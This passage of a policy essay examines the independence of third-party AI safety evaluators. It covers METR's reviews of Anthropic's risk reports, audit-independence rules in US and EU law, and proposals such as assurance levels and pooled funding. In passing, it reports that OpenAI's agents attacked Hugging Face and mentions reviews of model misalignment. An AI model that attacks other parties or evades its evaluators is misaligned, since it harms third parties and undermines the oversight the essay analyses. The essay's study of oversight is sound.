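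METR's October 2026 review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" because they used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in the newsletter thezvi, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

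By November the dispute concerned a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public report in August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

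In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that from her reading the threshold had apparently been crossed. According to the newsletter, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, they changed their minds because of the evidence, as one would hope of an impartial reviewer.

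Anthropic did not immediately revise its August claim. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions about the pace of research matched his own, and that METR had "complete independence" in reaching them. According to ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

Some of METR's November findings may not have hurt Anthropic. The company was planning to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors may have been pleased to hear how fast its models were improving. The finding about the threshold is better evidence of impartiality, because it suggested that Anthropic's public wording had been too reassuring.

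Anthropic also used its power over publication differently depending on what METR had seen. It changed nothing in October 2025 or October 2026, when METR was mostly commenting on Anthropic's own written case. When METR studied internal data in depth, Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Whether a developer uses its veto on a lightweight review is therefore a poor guide to what it will do when the evaluator knows more.

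### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had more at stake in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in because its agents had attacked another company. It still chose the investigators and could redact their report. METR, as usual, took no payment. In late July, before the report came out, METR published an outline of the questions such investigations should answer, the access they might need and how investigators should share their findings. Readers could compare the access METR got with the access it had said such investigations might need.

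Unlike most evaluations, this one had an obvious party on the other side. Hugging Face could have named one of the two investigators, much as each side in an arbitration names an arbitrator. That would have offset OpenAI's choice, but OpenAI could still have redacted the result.

### Why criticism is evidence but not proof

METR's criticisms are evidence of impartiality because a reviewer who only wanted to keep a developer happy would probably have published fewer of them. They are not proof, partly because a shrewd but lenient reviewer would also include a few objections to make a favourable conclusion more believable.

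METR's agreement with the overall conclusion of all five reports is even harder to interpret. If the risk really was low each time, an impartial reviewer and a lenient one would both have agreed. They would differ only over a model dangerous enough to hold back, and METR has not yet had to call any of Anthropic's models that dangerous in these reviews.

The public also sees only the reviews that took place. Suppose a developer considers five evaluators and quietly passes over the two strictest. A third declines because the terms are poor, and a fourth agrees to drop its most awkward question. The remaining reports may be honest and even quite critical, but they don't represent what all five would have found without restrictions. OpenAI's footnote acknowledging that METR had proposed a broader assessment is useful because outsiders rarely learn that a review's scope was narrowed.

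### How much a clean report is worth

An invented example shows how much the evaluator's strictness matters. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw, and evaluators never report a flaw that isn't there.

Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious flaw. A strict evaluator that misses 10% of the flawed models gives clean reports to 2 of them and to the 80 sound ones, so a model with a clean report has a 2 in 82 chance of a serious flaw, or about 2.4%. A lenient evaluator that misses half of them gives clean reports to 10 flawed models and the 80 sound ones, so the chance is 10 in 90, or about 11.1%. A clean report from either evaluator lowers the risk from the original 20%, but the remaining risk is more than four times as high with the lenient evaluator.

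A reader who thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be strict or lenient should put the risk after a clean report at about 7%. Even with strict evaluators, the developer can raise the risk by secretly hiring two and publishing a clean report if either writes one. The risk is then about 4.5%, compared with 2.4% for a single strict evaluator, provided that the two evaluators' mistakes are independent.

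The example has no false alarms, so any flaw that either evaluator reports is real. Real evaluators do raise false alarms, but one with a reason to be lenient is less likely to. The sceptical conclusion is therefore too broad. The developer's choice of evaluator is a reason to trust favourable findings less, but it may even be a reason to trust unfavourable ones more.

An impartial evaluator can also miss flaws if the test is too weak. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model's performance improved by up to 59% when it could process ten times as much text. Performance was still rising at the highest limit tested. A developer that gives an evaluator little time or computing power can therefore make a clean report less informative without influencing anyone's judgement.

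OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through its coding tool. This should help evaluators miss fewer of the models' dangerous abilities, but it means they rely on the developer's advice on how to find them.

### If evaluators had to meet the tests for judges

Some ties would clearly disqualify an evaluator under the courts' tests. Owning any shares in the developer would do so under the American statute for federal judges. That rule will become easier to break once Anthropic's shares trade publicly and employees of any evaluator can buy them. A fee that depends on the result would also disqualify an evaluator, as it did in *Tumey*. By analogy with *Williams*, someone who had made important decisions about a safeguard could not later judge whether it worked. Someone who lives with a member of the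 team under review would have to leave that assessment, though a colleague could probably take over.

Dependence on future access is harder to judge. METR has donors and can study other developers, but only Anthropic can let it examine Anthropic's unreleased models. If a court treated access as equivalent to income, METR's position would be close to that of the San Bernardino hearing officer. The argument for doing so seems fairly strong, because an evaluator's work depends so heavily on access, but the courts' decisions about financial interests do not settle the question.

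Disqualification, the courts' remedy, also works poorly for evaluators. When a court disqualifies a judge, another judge can hear the same evidence. If readers disregarded METR's reviews, they would often have only the developer's own report, because nobody else outside the company has seen the evidence. A developer might therefore appeal to the rule of necessity. The shortage of evaluators excuses using one that has ties, but it doesn't explain why the developer should choose it.

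A court sets aside a disqualified judge's decision whichever side it favoured, because both parties are entitled to a fair hearing. Readers of a safety report don't need to treat favourable and critical findings alike. METR's dependence on Anthropic's goodwill would count against its May 2026 review in court, but it makes the review's criticism more credible, because METR had an incentive to be lenient.

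## Rules that limit the reviewed party's control over its reviewer

American law requires public companies to have their accounts independently audited, and it bars their managers from choosing the auditor. New York City also requires an independent audit of software that employers use to screen job applicants, but it lets the employer choose almost any auditor with no direct stake in the software.

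A reviewed party can hold six powers over its reviewer: selecting them, paying them, rehiring or removing them, setting the scope of the review, controlling their access, and approving publication. Most rules that limit this control remove only one or two of these powers, so legislators usually combine several rules.

### Random assignment from a pool

If a lottery picks the reviewer, the reviewed party cannot choose a sympathetic one. A lottery also weakens the reviewer's hope of more work from that party, because the next reviewer is drawn by lot too. Random assignment was part of the reform that sharply reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

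Los Angeles County uses random assignment for the kind of hearing that San Bernardino County handled improperly. According to the county's *Hearing Officer Information*, a separate office assigns the hearing officer and checks for conflicts of interest. All officers have at least ten years of professional experience and 15 hours of training in running fair hearings, and they may not hear cases about departments they represent. But all 22 officers on a November 2025 copy of the county's list were senior lawyers in the county counsel's office, which represents the county.

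The lottery stops a department's lawyer from telephoning a hearing officer of his choice, as Alan Green did, but the officer still works for the county. A salaried lawyer earns the same whichever way she rules, so she has less reason than Abby Hyman had to worry about getting the next case. The county still decides whether to promote her, though, and her main job is to argue for it in other disputes. A clinic owner could reasonably doubt that a lottery among the county's own lawyers gives him a neutral judge.

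A reviewer's incentive to be lenient depends heavily on who controls the pool, as the formula for the hearing officer's incentive shows. Suppose an AI evaluator earns $200,000 per assessment and could get ten more assessments over the next five years. If the developer chooses freely, and a favourable report raises the evaluator's chance of getting that work from 0.3 to 0.8, the incentive is (0.8 − 0.3) × 10 × $200,000, or $1 million. If a lottery assigns the work and nobody can drop an evaluator because of its findings, a favourable report doesn't change that chance, so the incentive is zero.

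If the developer can strike names off the pool each year, and a critical report makes an evaluator 15 percentage points more likely to lose its place, the incentive is 0.15 × 10 × $200,000, or $300,000. That is still more than the fee for the assessment. The lottery removes most of the incentive, but it does not limit the developer's control over scope, access or publication, which the formula leaves out.

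The main drawback of a lottery is that it ignores who is best at the job. A specialist in biological weapons should not have to assess a model's hacking abilities, so AI evaluation would need a separate pool for each subject. There are a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so some pools would have two or three members. The developer would also have to trust every evaluator in the pool with its secrets, since any of them could be drawn.

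### Fixed terms and rotation

A reviewer limited to one term has no reason to please anyone to be reappointed. The Comptroller General, who heads the US Government Accountability Office and audits federal spending, serves a single term of 15 years. The president makes the appointment with the Senate's consent but cannot legally renew it, and the statute lets only Congress remove the Comptroller General.

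Financial auditing relies on rotation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it must step aside after five years, but the audit firm can keep the client indefinitely. The European Union requires listed companies to change firms, normally after ten years, although member states can allow up to 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender.

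Rotating partners reduces what an individual can gain from one client. By the fifth year, the lead partner has no further audits of that client to expect for some time. But the firm still wants the income, and the partner's colleagues will remember who lost the account. Rotating firms addresses this problem, but a ten-year limit still gives a firm a long period in which it hopes to keep the client.

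A new auditor needs time to learn how the company works. When the Government Accountability Office asked large audit firms about compulsory rotation in 2003, nearly all expected the first year with a new client to cost over 20% more than later years, though the firms had an obvious interest in opposing rotation. Familiarity also has drawbacks. In the factory inspections that Short and colleagues studied, inspectors found slightly fewer violations when they returned to a factory they had inspected before.

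A reviewer who can't be rehired may still hope for a job with the client. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Earlier drafts of California's bill AB 1405 included a broader rule for AI auditors, which would have barred them from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can negotiate one as soon as their part ends.

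### Selection by a body outside management

Sarbanes-Oxley makes a committee of the board directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. Members of this audit committee may not take consulting fees from the company or be otherwise affiliated with it. The company therefore still selects, pays and can remove its auditor, but the executives whose figures the auditor checks no longer have those powers.

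The arrangement adds little cost, because the committee already exists and the company was already paying for an audit. Its effectiveness depends on the directors, who may have ties to the executives, like the Blue Bell director who owed his career to the chief executive's family. A committee that meets a few times a year will also tend to ask the finance chief what he thinks of the auditor, and a finance chief who dislikes a strict auditor can say that the firm is slow or expensive.

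Another option is to have an outside organisation choose the auditor. In England, a not-for-profit company called Public Sector Audit Appointments chooses the auditors of nearly all councils and sets the scale of fees, so a council that dislikes its auditor cannot simply hire another one. This is a much stronger protection than an audit committee. It can stop a client from choosing a lenient auditor, but it does not ensure a good audit, and the system has had serious practical problems. For the financial year 2022–23, auditors finished only about 1% of these audits by the deadline, partly because fees had been low and too few qualified people wanted the work.

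### Pooled funding

A party that contributes to a common fund can't withhold a particular reviewer's fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes such a fund. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper uses spending figures of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

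Koivula and Tlaie propose that the fund also select the assessors, since a developer could otherwise still favour lenient ones. They would rotate assessors after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliate.

A voluntary fund gives its largest contributors some power over it. If five developers pay equal shares and one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and that risk may influence its managers' choice of the next assessor. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could provide the initial funding, which would make the fund's early independence harder to demonstrate.

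A compulsory levy prevents companies from withdrawing a reviewer's funding because they dislike an inspection. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, and requires listed companies to help fund it in proportion to their size. AI developers could pay a similar levy, but imposing one would require a statute, and developers would still control access to their models.

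MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage has proposed a simpler rule: "auditees can pay but not select". A developer's payment does less harm if someone else chooses the auditor. Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes and pilots AI audits. AVERI refuses cash from developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

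### Limits on other business

In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep Enron as a client. Congress reached a similar conclusion and passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling a client most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, designing its financial systems and doing its internal audits. The company's audit committee must approve any other services in advance.

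These limits reduce the money an auditor can lose by upsetting a client, and they stop auditors from checking their own work. The financial argument for them is weaker than it seems, since the study of struggling American companies by DeFond and colleagues found that auditors with larger consulting fees were no less likely to warn of failure. The argument against auditors checking their own work doesn't depend on money, because an auditor who designed a control has some professional pride at stake in it, much as the Pennsylvania chief justice did in a death sentence.

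The same problem arises in AI. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that a firm could help a developer design its safety controls, agree to a narrow review of them, and then issue a favourable report. Customers might read the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements for assessors would probably help its business, but the example is realistic. She also warns that expensive assurance could exclude smaller developers.

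A ban on other business does not affect the audit fee. It can even increase the pressure to keep a client, because a firm that only does audits may depend on each client more than a firm with more varied income. The ban also excludes consultants who know the client's systems well, which is a loss in a field with few experts.

### A right to publish

A reviewed party cannot suppress an unwelcome report if reviewers may publish without approval. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts delivered to the European Commission in July 2025, includes a limited right to do so. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models. The companies may not take legal or technical action against those evaluators for publishing findings if the evaluators test responsibly and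 follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

A right to publish after a deadline gives the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before criminals read about it, but doesn't let the developer block publication. A deadline is much easier to enforce than a developer's promise to withhold consent only for good reasons. However, the right covers what evaluators can learn from using a released model, and an embedded evaluator sees far more sensitive material, so Anthropic and OpenAI both insist on redactions.

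A developer can still deny its next contract to an evaluator who uses a right to publish. The right works best for evaluators who don't need the developer's permission to continue, such as researchers whose access the developer cannot easily withdraw.

### What the laws on technology audits require

Laws that require or regulate technology audits include some of these limits, but under nearly all of them the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor.

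Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The same auditor may not serve for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The platform must also publish the report. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but regulators receive the full text.

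Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms wrote most of them, while X hired FTI Consulting and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hired Holistic AI. Several reports reached negative conclusions about particular duties, and under the Commission's rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. So some auditors said that the platforms that chose and paid them had broken the law, which the simplest theory of auditor bias would not predict.

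The reports are less reassuring about how auditors decided what counted as compliance. The Act uses broad terms such as "in a timely manner", and some auditors relied partly on the platforms' own benchmarks and interpretations. A platform that supplies the standard can influence the result even if the auditor applies it strictly. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were among the ones readers cared about most.

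The Commission can open its own investigation and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. An auditor who approves a serious violation risks embarrassment if the Commission finds it. That risk probably explains some of the auditors' negative conclusions. An AI evaluator in a place without an active regulator would not have the same reason to be careful.

### New York's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when enforcement is weak. Since July 2023, the law has required employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to have had the tool audited for bias within the past year and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets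 no minimum ratio.

An auditor counts as independent under the city's rules if it can exercise objective and impartial judgment. It must not have helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it may not have an employment relationship with, or a significant financial interest in, the employer or the tool's vendor. The rules do not limit how often the employer may hire the same auditor.

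The auditor's independence has mattered less than the employer's power to decide whether the law applies. The rules cover only tools that carry great weight in a decision, and an employer can decide privately that its tool does not. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found audit reports from 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many did not use a covered tool.

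In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the city was enforcing the law ineffectively. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

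Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most violations. The comptroller's finding also supports having a second reviewer with a different employer, because the city's own department had looked at the same websites and found much less.

### Illinois and California

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest AI developers to hire a third party every year, starting in January 2028, to check that they comply with the part of the Act on safety frameworks. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to MINT Research. The requirement covers developers of the models that require the most computation, if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

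The developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, must see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions, and must list the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on the audit. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

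The Act calls for an annual audit, which gives the developer a contract to offer each year. Because the Act has no rule on rotation or reappointment, an auditor can hope to keep the client indefinitely. The San Bernardino hearing officer was in a similar position, but an AI developer's contract is probably worth far more.

The Act also gives the developer a lot of influence over the scope of the audit. It lists the subjects that a safety framework must cover, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the developer writes the framework. The auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, and so with its own framework. A developer that commits to very little will pass more easily, although readers can compare published frameworks.

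The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and the auditor's report "with appropriate redactions". It may redact trade secrets and material that could harm security, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as it safely can. The state also receives the redacted version. The section on audits does not give officials a right to the unredacted report. Another part of the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters expected that officials might obtain some. The EU's regulators are much better placed to check whether a platform has hidden unfavorable findings.

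California enacted SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under this law, a state agency is to designate independent verification organisations with proven expertise in AI risk. By 2028 the agency must write the criteria and the procedures for suspending organisations that have conflicts of interest or make serious misrepresentations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a party may pay for its own assessment at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The organisation should not depend on that party for its operations or management, and must remain free from its control in reaching conclusions.

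A list that the state controls is better than the lists that Hooters and Indian Railways wrote for their own disputes, because a developer cannot remove a strict organisation from it. But SB 813 lets the developer choose any organisation on the list, or none, since assessment is voluntary. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence if it followed the state's standards. This gives companies a reason both to get an assessment and to prefer a favourable one.

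The other California law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law. From 2029 they must register with the state, which can remove them for violations. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has any interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. Its report must describe gaps in its access and anything in scope that it did not assess.

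The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it. The law protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct to the state, which could matter if a junior auditor sees a partner drop a finding to keep a client. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow their own profession's.

### Comparing the definitions of independence

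| Law | Who selects | Who pays | Main ties and terms that the law forbids | Limit on repeat work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Board's audit committee | Company | Most consulting for the client; recent auditors in senior finance posts | Partners: five years; firm: none |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platform | Platform | Related services within 12 months before or after; result-based fees | Ten consecutive years |
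| New York Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Role in the tool; employment or financial interest during the audit | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Financial interest of either party in the other; result-based fees | None |
| California SB 813 | Assessed party, if it wants an assessment | Assessed party | Dependence or control; result-based fees | None |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified; normally the audited company | Normally the audited company | Any tie reasonably expected to impair independence; auditing one's own work | None |

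The same evaluator can meet one definition and fail another. Accenture, for example, is both an evaluator and a business partner of Anthropic. SB 813's criteria might not exclude it, because so large a firm probably doesn't depend on Anthropic. The Digital Services Act, if it applied to AI, would cover services that Accenture sold Anthropic on the audited matters, but probably not the two companies' joint sale of Claude to others.

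In Illinois, the answer would depend on whether a commercial partnership counts as a "financial interest in the other party". Owning shares plainly counts, but a court could decide either way about shared sales. AB 1405 is the most likely of these laws to exclude Accenture, because it mentions business relationships and its test is what they would reasonably be expected to do. It is also the only one of the four whose wording could easily cover a close friendship or romantic relationship between an evaluator and a member of the developer's staff.

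AB 1405's test resembles the courts' test for apparent bias. Both are broad enough to catch ties that nobody thought to list, but people can argue indefinitely about how they apply. Illinois's more specific rule is easier to apply but also easier to avoid. American financial auditing combines the two approaches. It forbids a list of services and also requires that a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment.

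None of the AI laws in the table prevents the audited company from rehiring an auditor for being lenient. The bans on result-based fees address the temptation in *Tumey* but not the one in San Bernardino, which came from the prospect of another appointment.

The EU's code of practice also leaves the choice to the developer. Apart from the rules on released models, a signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for serious risks. It can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable. One way to search, the code suggests, is a public call lasting 20 business days. According to AVERI, as cited by MINT Research, signatories must also give evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code therefore addresses rushed testing, which the American laws mostly do not, but a developer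 can still pick the evaluator it finds easiest to work with.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an evaluator free from outside influence may reach the wrong conclusion if the developer controls what it sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses particular systems. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
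- **Level 2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at how the company manages risk. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Level 3** takes still less on trust. The paper considers it technically and organisationally out of reach for now.
- **Level 4** is also out of reach. At this level, the auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

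The levels are useful because "an independent audit found no serious problem" can mean very different things. In its first review of Anthropic, METR took many of the company's claims on good faith. A label showing this would help readers who don't read the footnotes. But the levels mostly measure access and scope, so a developer could choose a sympathetic evaluator, give it excellent access and truthfully report a high level.

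Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. They recommend that auditors be supervised by a nonprofit, modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke their accreditation.

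If every contract gave evaluators the same access and the same right to publish, a developer couldn't choose an evaluator for demanding less of either, but it could still choose the one with the mildest judgment. Some of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for evaluations, so it is not surprising they favour a larger industry. The paper's proposals to supervise and discipline auditors serve their interests less.

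Technology may reduce one of the drawbacks of deep access. In August 2026, AVERI tested a small Google model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that neither side can look into. Google could not see the test questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and checking code. However, Google's own software helped verify the enclave, and AVERI could not inspect all of the code. The public learned that the method worked, but AVERI gave its results to Google confidentially and neither published a safety score.

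### When the government chooses

Governments could choose the evaluators or employ their own. A government has the authority to demand access and has no product to sell. But it may want its own country's companies to win, or be in a dispute with one of them, and it can control its evaluator as thoroughly as a developer can.

The US Commerce Department has a small AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 it hired a former Anthropic researcher as its director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive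 order. The centre continued to test models internally.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

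The November report relies on two anonymous former officials, and neither it nor the October report shows that anyone changed a finding. Some people also think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose too, since a detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers. But the centre could withhold the dangerous details and still publish a short conclusion about each model.

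Without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is being lenient to please an administration that wants American companies to lead, or harsh towards a company the administration dislikes. A developer with political allies might prefer a government evaluator to an independent one. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may only want competent testing, but a reviewed party's support for its reviewer is not much evidence that the reviewer is independent.

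Secure tenure is the usual protection for a government reviewer, but *Slaughter* has made it harder to provide in the United States. Congress may still be able to protect the head of a centre that only tests models and reports on them, with no power to act on its findings. Congress could also require the centre to publish its findings by a fixed date, so that publication would not depend on anyone's courage. An official who wanted to hide a finding would then have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it.

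A government can also choose an evaluator without employing it. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself when it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It may appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf and can demand access to the model. The developer keeps its own evaluators. Neither side's choice is neutral, but each evaluator knows that another, with a different employer, may examine the same model.
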